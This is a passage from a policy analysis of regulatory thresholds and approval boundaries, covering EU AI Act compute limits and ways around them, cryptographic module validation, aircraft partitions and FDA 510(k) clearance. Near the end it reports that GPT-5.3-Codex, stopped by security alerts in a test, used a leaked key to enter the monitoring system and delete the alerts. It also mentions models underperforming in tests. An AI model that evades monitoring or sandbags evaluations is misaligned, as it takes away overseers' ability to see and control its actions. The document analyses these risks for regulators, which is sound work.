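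Fine-tuning is the most obvious way to stay under a compute limit. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stop, and later fine-tune it with another 3 × 10²⁴. This fails in the EU because the AI Act counts both amounts toward its limit. California also adds later fine-tuning to the original run. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, so that regulators don't have to track thousands of small adaptations. They derive the figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to performance. Under that law, a model needs about 14.4% more compute before its general performance improves detectably.

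That reasoning is weaker for specific skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A developer could make a model much better at one dangerous task while barely changing its total compute, however a regulator counts it.

The second technique is to reuse an existing model. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In a variant called kickstarting, the student can outperform its teacher. In another, called reincarnation, a new system that learns by trial and reward starts from what an earlier one learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten, and they suggest lowering the EU limit to 10²⁴ for such models. Their estimate is generous, because some of their examples compare the size of student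 and teacher rather than the compute, and among the models they plot, the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

A developer could train a teacher model above the limit, keep it in-house and sell only a student model distilled from it. The Commission does not count the teacher's training towards the student's total, so the student can stay under the limit. The teacher may still be covered, because the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others, and could argue that teaching the student is such a process. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The state then agreed to bring its law closer to California's,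 which has no separate rule for distillation.

In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parts to a trained model and continues training. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch, and Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%. Splitting the work into two runs, each below the limit, does not help in the EU, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights (the values of a model's parameters) that a developer reuses. But expansion can still keep a model under the limit by reducing the total compute it needs. If expansion saves half, a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch needs only 8 × 10²⁴, and the presumption does not apply.

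Pistillo and Villalobos would correct for this with a lower limit for expanded models, perhaps 5 × 10²⁴ or even 2 × 10²⁴. The regulator would need to list efficient techniques and how much each one lowers the limit, and developers would soon find techniques that were not on the list.

The fourth technique shifts the work from training to *inference*, running the finished model. A developer can have a model write hundreds of answers and pick the best, or reason for much longer before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. The gains then level off, except in mathematics and programming. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁶, and a regulator that looks only at training would not notice.

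Cost limits this last technique, because few companies could afford to spend a thousand times more on every customer's question. But someone who wants a single working cyberattack might pay that much, and that person may be a user rather than the developer. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting likely inference use in advance, which would require the developer to predict what its customers will do.

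### What to count

How much of this a limit catches depends on the accounting. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles:

- count everything the developer spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned versions;
- leave out what other people spent on models and data that are free to all;
- leave out work that only reduces risks to society;
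- accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable;
- require an itemised report that an auditor can check;
- set separate limits for compute and for money, and apply the rules if a developer crosses either;
- update the limits and the accounting rules regularly.

Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the teacher model, R1. Casper and colleagues would count R1's compute, whereas the Commission would not. The Commission's approach makes some sense, because one teacher may train dozens of students, and adding its full compute to each would put small, weak models over the limit. But a developer with one teacher and one student has in effect made a single expensive product.

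The Commission is stricter about synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best 10 and does not publish them, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count compute used for publicly available synthetic data, failed experiments or safety testing. Excluding safety testing is sensible because a developer close to the limit could otherwise stay under it by testing less.

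Leaving out public data creates another loophole, because a developer could publish its synthetic data and then train on it without counting the compute used to make it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within the six months before the project began. The Commission has no such rule.

The separate spending limit addresses a substitution that a compute limit misses. Text written by paid experts may cost millions but uses no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but uses a lot. With only one limit, a developer can choose whichever kind of text uses less of what the regulator measures.

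Providers can use any estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵. This allowance is reasonable for an estimate made before training ends, but a model reported at anywhere from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side of the limit.

### An example with a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model

Training the 400-billion-parameter model described above takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU limit, so its developer must notify the Commission and accept the duties for models with systemic risk.

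Under the Commission's indicative test, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which makes the threshold here 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not normally become a provider, but one that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ does. Because the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the second company's model does too. The test applies only to outside companies, because the Commission treats a developer's later changes to its own model as part of the same model.

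If the second company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of the legal limit, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same project of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then make the company a provider. Customers who modify very large models therefore have a reason to ask how much compute the original took, and a developer that keeps this secret makes its model less attractive to them.

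Three companies could also modify the model in turn, each using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they would add 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most of another large training run, but none of them would have used a third of the original compute. The Commission does say that what matters is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could disregard the number. It also acknowledges that few modifications are likely to reach a third at present. A company that removes a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning may change the model's risk considerably while using far less compute than that.

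Suppose the original developer trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. The teacher generates 2 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ for this teacher, so this adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer keeps every token it generates. The total is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the limit.

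If the developer instead has the teacher write ten tokens for each one it keeps, generation takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and the total rises to 1.9 × 10²⁵, almost twice the limit. If it publishes the selected text before training, it could argue that none of the generation counts, which would bring the total down to 3 × 10²⁴. The student is the same in both cases, but publishing lets the developer's rivals train on the data too.

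### Why compute limits are useful, and how they wear out

Despite these gaps, a compute limit is an inexpensive way for regulators to decide which models to examine first. Pistillo and Villalobos found that about 20 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, out of more than one million on the sharing site Hugging Face and many others elsewhere. A regulator that had to test every model before deciding which ones mattered would need an enormous staff, and small developers would pay for tests that found nothing.

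A limit on training operations becomes less effective as developers find methods, such as distillation and model expansion, that produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to revise its limit.

Over time, a fixed limit can cover ordinary models and miss dangerous ones. The AI Act aims at models that match the most advanced ones, but as the leading developers spend more on training, a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP may be ordinary and still face the presumption. An efficient model below the limit may also be able to help with an attack that only the largest models could have helped with in 2024. Raising the limit fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. The Commission can adjust the limit and add other measures, such as benchmarks.

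Avoidance is also hard to recognise because smaller training runs save money. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run at around $100 million. At that rate, a developer that cuts a run from 2 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP saves about $11 million, and the resulting model is usually cheaper to run as well. The developer would do this even in a country with no AI law, so a regulator can infer very little about its motives from a model that falls just under the limit.

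The method used to study Japanese cars could help in principle, but Ito and Sallee had the exact weights of thousands of configurations on both sides of each step. There are few large AI models, developers often keep their compute secret, and those that stay below the EU limit don't have to tell anyone they came close. The best evidence would be a cluster of models that moved when the limit moved, as the cars did, or an internal document in which a developer cited the law as its reason for stopping.

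### A secret benchmark

The alternative to a compute limit is to measure ability directly. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 uses a classified capability benchmark to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". An efficient model that scored highly would be covered however little compute went into it, so a developer could not avoid coverage just by using one of the four techniques to lower the model's compute count. Expanded inference would affect the result only if the testers ran the model with as much computation as a determined user would.

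Keeping the test classified makes it harder to game. If the benchmark were public, a developer could train on similar questions to look impressive, or remove just enough skill to score a point below the cut-off while leaving related dangers untouched. A developer that has never seen the questions cannot do either with much precision. If it avoids coverage by making the model worse at whole areas of dangerous work, such as designing pathogens, most people would welcome that.

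Secrecy gives less protection once developers learn their results. Suppose a developer has its own test that tracks the official one on a scale of 0 to 100, and can submit as many versions as it likes. Each result of "covered" or "not covered" lets the developer halve the range that could contain the cut-off, so seven submissions would locate it to within about one point. Officials could make this harder by limiting submissions or varying the questions. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from underperforming in testing, whether on purpose or because the testers failed to draw out what it can do.

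Secret tests also create problems for honest developers. A company can calculate its training compute in advance, but it cannot predict its model's score on a test it has never seen, so it may learn that the model is covered only after paying to build it. Outside researchers cannot check whether the questions measure anything dangerous, and a developer that thinks its model was wrongly classified has little evidence to support an appeal. A government could publish the areas it tests and some retired questions without revealing the current ones. It could also use compute to decide which models to test first, and test a sample of smaller models to see whether the compute limit excludes any that should be covered.

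## Deciding what object the approval covers

A regulator that requires approval for a product must also decide how much of the product the approval covers. The maker can change anything outside that boundary without asking, but a change inside it may lead to re-review. Engineers therefore have a reason to put the parts they expect to change often outside the boundary and to leave the parts inside alone.

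### The validated part of OpenSSL

US federal agencies must protect their data with cryptographic modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard. A module is the hardware or software that performs functions such as encryption and digital signing. An accredited laboratory tests the module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a Canadian agency then review the results and issue a certificate, usually for five years. The certificate covers a particular version of what is inside the module's *cryptographic boundary*.

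OpenSSL is a software library that many websites and programs use to encrypt their connections. Much of its code does other jobs, such as reading the certificates that prove a website's identity. In OpenSSL 3, the developers put the functions that need validation into a separate module, the FIPS provider, which the rest of the library loads when it runs. According to OpenSSL's support policy, a validated provider works unchanged with any supported release of the library from 3.0 onwards. A company can therefore keep updating the rest of the library for years without changing the provider.

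OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* shows how much a narrow boundary helps. It lists 99 security flaws found since version 3.0.0 and marks nine as affecting the provider, plus one "maybe". Companies could fix nearly all of the other 89 without touching validated code. A few of the 89 are in cryptographic code, but for processor types that the validation didn't cover. If the boundary had enclosed the whole library, each of those fixes would have produced an unvalidated version. But the narrow boundary also means that the review leaves out the code where most of the known flaws were found.

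Testing laboratories encourage developers to keep the approved module small. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation for the laboratory Lightship Security, recommends choosing the "smallest usable boundary", reusing it as much as possible, and freezing the code, including the versions of outside components. This is direct evidence that the review influences design, although it doesn't show how many developers follow the advice. A small module also has advantages unrelated to re-review, since it costs less to test and has less code in which to miss a mistake.

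### When the flaw is inside the boundary

When a maker fixes a flaw in a validated module, the certificate does not cover the new version. The flawed version remains validated. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) recommends installing the fix anyway and getting the new version through an expedited review as quickly as possible.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* restricts that expedited route to the fix itself and anything the fix directly affects. When the new version passes, the old one normally loses its validation, unless the maker can show that users can avoid the problem by following the module's documented security policy. A maker that wants to add improvements at the same time needs a different route. One such route allows changes to less than 30% of the security features in each category, such as algorithms, services or self-tests. Changing two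 security services out of ten counts as 20%. In a module with only five services, the same two changes would count as 40% and require a full validation, so a smaller boundary can make a module more expensive to maintain.

Validation has often been slow enough to make these rules matter. OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2023), prepared for the review of version 3.1.2, is dated 29 December 2023. OpenSSL (2025) announced the validation on 11 March 2025, more than 14 months later. By then the developers had fixed three flaws in later, uncertified versions that were still present in the certified provider from 3.1.2. Two of them could make a check on an oversized key take a very long time. The third could leak information through the time the module took to sign something. OpenSSL suggested avoiding that kind of signature wherever an attacker might be running programs in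 the same data centre, which is hard to rule out on rented cloud servers.

In October 2025 Lawlor said that validation at the lowest security level usually took about a year, of which testing took only two to four months. Roughly 15 people were running the whole programme, and 236 modules were in process. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, acknowledge that reviews have "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and with faster software releases. The queue has since shortened. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed 182 modules on 24 November, and only 12 of the 174 it named were still waiting for a review to begin, so the older figures may overstate the wait a developer faces now.

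FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, decided not to wait for faster reviews. Its policy, approved in January, generally favours a patched but unvalidated encryption module over a validated one with known flaws (FedRAMP, 2025). Cloud companies may use the latest patches to a validated module, called an "update stream", if they can show that major new versions go to NIST's validation programme within six months of release. The policy also aims to avoid giving companies a reason to leave out encryption to escape the rule on modules.

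Makers responded within months. In August, Bouncy Castle (2025), which produces cryptographic software, began offering patches for its validated modules, citing the new policy. The technology hadn't changed, so this is unusually clear evidence that a review rule had been holding back security fixes. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) has since clarified that an update stream does not include newly added algorithms, because nobody has validated them.

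### The target of evaluation

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its certificates each cover a *target of evaluation*, which may be a whole product or only some of its features in a particular configuration. For example, a firewall company could leave remote administration out of the target. A customer who switched it on would be using a feature the evaluators had not examined.

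The certificate applies only to the versions it names. If a product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, the new version has no certificate, as CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains, although the developer can apply to extend the old one. What happens next depends on the size of the change:

- A *minor change* affects security so little that an independent evaluator does not need to repeat any work. The developer analyses the effects and asks the certification body to maintain the certificate.
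- A *major change* could undermine the original findings, so an evaluator has to examine the product again.

One risk is that a developer divides a major change into several minor ones. To address this, IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, requires developers to compare the latest version with the originally certified version as well as the previous one. New methods of attack are another risk. According to JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices*, maintenance ignores them and considers only the effect of the developer's changes. A smart card could keep its certificate through several small updates even if attackers had since learned how to break it.

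### Partitions in aircraft computers

An approval boundary can also be a physical or technical barrier that stops faults from spreading. OpenSSL's boundary is a weak barrier because the provider normally runs in the same memory as the code around it. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in an earlier version's connection code, outside the validated module of the time, but it still let attackers read secret keys from a server's memory.

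Airliners once used a separate computer for almost every function. Newer ones run many functions on shared computers, which saves weight and wiring. The industry standard ARINC 653 describes an operating system that keeps the programs for these functions apart. Each program runs in a *partition* with its own memory and a fixed share of the processor's time.

Suppose a computer repeats a cycle of 100 milliseconds, with 50 for the pilots' display, 30 for fuel monitoring and 20 for a maintenance log. If a bug sends the log program into an endless loop, the operating system interrupts it when its 20 milliseconds are up and runs the next program. The display still gets its 50 milliseconds, and the log program cannot overwrite the display's memory.

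DO-297, guidance that the standards body RTCA published in 2005, builds certification around this separation. An authority can accept the shared computer, each program and the combined system in separate steps. If the maker later changes the maintenance log, it has to show that the new log is acceptable and affects nothing else, but it does not have to repeat all the work on the display. Without partitions, a fault in the log could disable the display, so the log would have to be developed as rigorously as the display. Partitions therefore reduce both the work of re-review and the danger of a change.

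The maker has to prove that the barrier between programs works. The operating system and hardware that enforce it need at least as much scrutiny as the most critical program they protect. The maker must also find everything the programs still share. Two programs with separate memory may use the same cache, a small store of recently used data, and one can slow the other down by filling it. Multicore processors make this harder to control because programs on different cores run at the same time.

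Even a perfect barrier between programs does not stop one from sending wrong data to another over a permitted connection. If a new version of the fuel program reports 5 tonnes when the tanks hold 3, the display will show 5 even though it is working correctly. So the maker also has to check every program that relies on the changed program's output.

### Four possible boundaries for an AI model

A regulator could approve the weights alone, which are easy to identify because any change to the file is detectable. It could approve a model version, meaning the weights plus the settings and standing instructions the developer ships with them. A wider approval could add the safeguards around the model, such as filters. The widest would cover the whole product, including its tools and any other models it uses.

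| Approval covers | If a filter changes | If tools change | If the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No re-review | No re-review | Review the new weights |
| Model version | No re-review | No re-review, unless the instructions change too | Review the new version |
| Model with safeguards | Retest the filter with the same model | No re-review, unless the tool offers a way around the filter | Retest the model and check that the filter still works with it |
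| Whole product | Retest the filter and the parts that rely on it | Test what the model can do with the new tools | Retest the model and every part that relies on it |

An approval that covers only the model's weights would let a developer update its filter within hours to block a newly discovered attack. It would also let the developer weaken the filter just as quickly. Suppose users send 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter catches 95% of them, so 50 get through. If customers complain about false alarms and the developer loosens the filter to catch 90%, 100 get through, twice as many as before, even though the approved weights haven't changed.

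An approval that covers only a model's weights could also influence how developers make the model safe. Training it to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights and would reopen the approval, while adding an outside filter would not. Developers might then rely on filters even where better training would be more effective, and anyone who stole the weights would get a model without the filters. This is a prediction, since no AI law yet ties approval to the weights in this way.

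Approving the whole product would catch both problems, but a developer may change some part of an AI product every day. If each change needed permission, the developer might leave a weak filter in place to avoid another review, just as companies have kept validated cryptographic modules with known flaws. FedRAMP's solution would carry over fairly well. Developers could make urgent safety fixes immediately and have them reviewed soon afterwards, but they couldn't use this shortcut to add new abilities.

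### How the EU defines a model

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models must also apply to a defined object. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies its safety and security chapter to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. A company assessing such a model must still consider the software it can reasonably expect people to build around the model, and the computing power available when the model runs. A new tool can therefore change the assessment even though it isn't part of the model. The company must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it defines and justifies.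 These can include giving more people access to the model or giving the model new ways to act.

Under the code, a company's risk assessment must cover all versions of a model. A developer that offers a version with strict filters to the public and one with fewer filters to selected security firms cannot assess only the public version and treat the result as covering both. Its report to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions and how their safeguards and risks differ. Outside evaluators normally get access to both the most capable version on the market and a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

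For comparisons between models, the code treats each version separately. A developer that wants to reduce its work by citing an earlier, safer model has to compare specific versions. Otherwise, it could use the good record of a heavily filtered version to support a new one without the filters.

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it treats the provider's later changes as part of the same model. A provider that fine-tuned a model for two years and renamed it would therefore still have the same model. The provider's duties continue for the whole period, and the code can require it to repeat the full risk assessment.

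This approach makes it harder to shed obligations by renaming a product. It could also give a developer a small reason to keep extending an old model, because a new pre-training run can require a new notification and report. That incentive is probably slight compared with the cost of pre-training and the demand for better models, and there is no evidence that any developer has planned its training this way.

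### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the "High" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, so it treated the model as if it had. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Users can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. The company shows in its logs which model answered, so developers whose requests were wrongly flagged can find out why the answers got worse.

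OpenAI says it chose this design as a precaution, and there is no evidence that it did so to avoid a review. The routing also did not lead to a milder classification for the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) assesses the model's abilities and its safeguards separately, so a good filter can't make a dangerous model look safe.

The fallback reduces the model's hacking ability without removing it. Of the 11 simulated network attacks that OpenAI ran on both models, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking solved seven. The safeguard reduces hacking ability by roughly the difference between the two models, minus whatever the classifiers miss.

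The four boundaries would treat changes to this product differently. If OpenAI made the classifiers more lenient, an approval of the weights would stand. An approval of the model with its safeguards would require new tests of the classifiers, but not of the model's hacking ability. The cloud version of Codex first ran without internet access, and OpenAI then let users turn it on for each project. That change would affect only an approval of the whole product, although it exposes the model to malicious instructions on websites. If OpenAI trained new weights, all four boundaries would require a review, and the wider ones would also require a check that the old classifiers still recognised dangerous work by the new model.

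A regulator could easily overlook a change to the fallback model. If OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 in that role with a stronger model, the main model's weights and the classifiers would stay the same, but users with harmful requests would get more capable help. The regulator would notice only if the approval also covered the fallback model.

Anthropic used a similar arrangement in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It announced Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5. For the Commission, whether two such products count as one model depends on whether they share a pre-training run, whatever the company calls them.

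Neither kind of routing isolates a danger as firmly as an aircraft partition does. Classifiers make mistakes, and a user may be able to split an attack into steps that each look harmless. Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and networks the model can reach, is closer to a partition because the operating system enforces it whatever the model does.

Such a barrier can still have an unnoticed gap, as OpenAI found in its own testing. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many security alerts that the test environment stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log that the designers had left readable, used the key to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods without success. Before letting a developer change tools or models behind such a barrier without re-review, a regulator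 would need evidence that someone had searched for such shared routes at least as persistently as the model did.

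## Approving a product because it resembles an earlier one

A company whose new product is not covered by an existing approval may avoid a full review by showing that the product resembles one already on sale. Most medical devices that the FDA reviews reach the American market this way, including nearly all that use AI. The EU's Code of Practice gives AI developers a similar shortcut for their models.

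### How the 510(k) route works

In 1976, Congress gave FDA general power to review medical devices before sale. Many devices were already on the market, and requiring a full review of every later device would have protected their makers from competition. To avoid this, Congress placed new devices in Class III by default but made an exception for any device that was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This exception is called the 510(k) route, after the section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires the maker to notify FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling.

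The maker first chooses a *predicate device*, the legally marketed product with which FDA will compare the new one. As Kim (2026) explains in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, it can be a competitor's product, or one that FDA cleared by comparison with something older still. FDA then works through up to four questions:

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, the maker cannot use this route.
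2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? A significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features counts as a difference.
3. If there are differences, do they raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? An infrared thermometer raises much the same question as a mercury one, which is whether it reads correctly. A skin patch that also releases a drug raises a new one, about the dose.
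4. If the questions are the same, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

The FDA may ask for clinical data only if it needs them for the comparison, and it must consider the least burdensome way to make that comparison. Makers of surgical mesh had to supply laboratory or animal tests, as Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) note in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, so Kim goes too far in describing the route as having no testing requirements.

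Once the FDA clears a device, other makers can use it as a predicate, an earlier device they compare theirs to. A device that fails the comparison needs full approval or, if its risk is low to moderate, can go through the De Novo route. That route requires the maker to show that a new kind of device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate.

A maker can save a lot of time by staying close to an earlier device. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) covers every such device that FDA authorised in 2024. The median wait was 151 days through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo. If delay costs 4 million a month, as in the earlier invented example, the longer wait costs about 29 million more. But only nine devices took the De Novo route, and new kinds of device are harder to review, so finding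 a predicate would not always save the full seven months.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays for a radiologist to check. It then develops a version good enough to report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Selling it for that purpose would change the intended use, so the company might sell it as a better marking tool instead. Patients would keep the human check, but a hospital with too few radiologists would not get the product that could help it most.

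Kim suspects that AI developers choose products that fit existing Class II categories in order to avoid full approval. About 99% of AI devices are in Class II, compared with 73% of all non-exempt devices (those that require notification) the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2024. The suspicion is reasonable, but most AI devices analyse medical images for a doctor, which would often put them in Class II even if developers weren't trying to avoid full approval.

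### Equivalence and safety

A device that is equivalent to an unsafe predicate can be just as unsafe. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference between equivalence and safety in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker that failed because of a faulty wire. Medtronic argued that federal clearance protected it from the patient's claims under state law. The Court disagreed because the 510(k) process had compared the device with earlier ones and had not established that its design was safe. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for a full approval.

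The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, similarly concluded in 2011 that clearance was not a finding of safety or effectiveness, and that FDA could not make it one as long as the legal test was equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended replacing the clearance process, but did not conclude that the cleared devices on the market were generally unsafe.

Resemblance to an earlier product can be good evidence of safety. If surgeons have used an implant for twenty years with few problems, a copy with a slightly longer screw is probably safe too. The evidence gets weaker when another maker copies the copy and changes the alloy, and a third adapts that version for a different joint. *Predicate creep* is the drift of devices away from the original as the FDA clears each one based on its similarity to the last. According to *Identification of predicate creep under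 the 510(k) process*, it can involve new materials, new power sources, or use in a different part of the body.

### The ancestry of a hip and a mesh

DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The surfaces could shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. In 2013 Ardaugh and colleagues traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. Kim reports that it had six immediate predicates, none of which combined all of its features. DePuy could therefore point to a precedent for each feature even though the combination was new.

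Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, which normally requires full approval. But the law let makers of older Class III types keep using 510(k) until FDA wrote a rule requiring full approval, and FDA was slow to write those rules. Between 2003 and 2007, FDA cleared 228 of the 342 Class III devices submitted this way, according to figures from Congress's audit office cited in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (2012).

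The hip implant's history shows how long a chain of approvals based on resemblance can get. But Ardaugh and colleagues chose the implant because it had failed, so its history can't show how often devices with long chains fail, or whether devices with short chains fail less often.

Heneghan and colleagues traced a family of mesh devices. Surgeons had used Mersilene, a polyester mesh, to repair hernias since 1954. In 1996 FDA cleared the ProteGen Sling, a mesh for the pelvic floor, with Mersilene as its predicate, although nobody had tested Mersilene in that part of the body, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. Other makers then used the ProteGen Sling as a predicate. When FDA published guidance on mesh in 1999, it asked for tests of tensile and burst strength but not of repeated loading, which an implant undergoes in the body over many years.

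Heneghan and colleagues searched FDA's databases forward from these two products and found 61 related devices, but no clinical trial evidence in any of the submissions. For the 29 mesh products whose dates they could compare, the first published randomised trial came a median of five years after clearance. In the meantime, surgeons implanted the mesh in many women, some of whom suffered infections, perforated organs or mesh that wore through the vaginal wall. Boston Scientific had withdrawn the ProteGen Sling in the late 1990s, but that didn't cancel the clearances of devices descended from it.

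In 2012 FDA issued 119 orders for safety studies of mesh already on sale. In 79 cases the maker stopped selling the product, and in 26 it changed the stated use so that the order no longer applied. Only 11 orders led to studies, which the makers combined into seven, and none of the seven had reported results by March 2017. Withdrawing a mesh of doubtful safety protects future patients, but women who already had one never got the evidence a study would have produced. FDA moved mesh for pelvic organ prolapse into Class III in 2016. In 2019 it ordered the last makers to stop selling the mesh for repairs through the vagina because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

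Heneghan and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some products. Their lead author was an expert witness in a medical device case. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* shows that the public record is also limited. Of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants, two predate the 1976 law and six have no summary in FDA's database. The summaries for the other three mention laboratory tests without giving results, and none presents clinical data. Some makers may have had evidence that FDA never published, but doctors could not have used it.

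### Predicates with a recall

FDA's rules allow a maker to choose a predicate that is under recall. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined whether this affects patients. The study covered 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

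Makers used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices whose predicates had not been recalled (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

The 44% applies to devices that had already failed, not to all cleared devices. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a figure of 4.3% for cleared devices whose predicate had an ongoing recall. The absolute risk may also be small. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) counted Class I recalls for 0.3% of the devices they studied. If that were the ordinary risk, 6.4 times that risk would be about 2%.

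The comparison also does not prove that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. A new infusion pump can inherit a design flaw from an old one, but it may also be recalled because pumps are complicated and the FDA watches them closely. Even so, a sixfold difference is large enough that the FDA should ask a maker what went wrong with a recalled predicate and how the new design avoids it.

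Comparing 510(k) with full approval is harder because far more devices go through 510(k). From 2003 to 2007, FDA reviewed about 60 510(k) submissions for every original application for full approval. The 2012 review reports that 71% of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k), but that figure doesn't adjust for the difference in volume. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices and found that the fully approved ones had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those cleared through 510(k), and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall.

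Full review is mostly for the most dangerous devices, such as implants that keep people alive. Even after excellent reviews, these would have serious recalls more often than devices approved by resemblance, so their higher recall rate doesn't show that full review is harmful. Full review still misses many problems. Craven (2026) reported in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that 35% of the 193 high-risk devices in one study had a serious recall. The recalls came a median of 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months.

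### AI devices and their predicates

Kim counts 1,247 AI devices that FDA had authorised, 1,195 (96%) of them through 510(k). Some descend from products that contained no AI. In 2020, for instance, FDA cleared WRDensity, which uses AI to assess breast density from scans. Kim traced its predicates through a series of products without AI back to 1991, where FDA's records for the chain ended.

AI devices are often cleared because they resemble earlier devices that had no AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, mapped the predicates (the earlier devices cited for comparison) of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third originated from devices without AI in the first generation. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. In the 2024 clearances that Almarie and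 colleagues studied, 50 of the 141 different predicates had no AI.

Some of the comparisons seem far-fetched. Innolitics' *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?*, an analysis by a consultancy, identifies 85 devices whose predicate was for a different region of the body. One company compared software that measures ovarian follicles with software that outlines the chambers of the heart. Another compared a tool for measuring the lower spine with one that measures brain volume. According to Innolitics, FDA did not ask for evidence about patients' health in these cases, but it repeatedly asked how well the software performed on the new part of the body.

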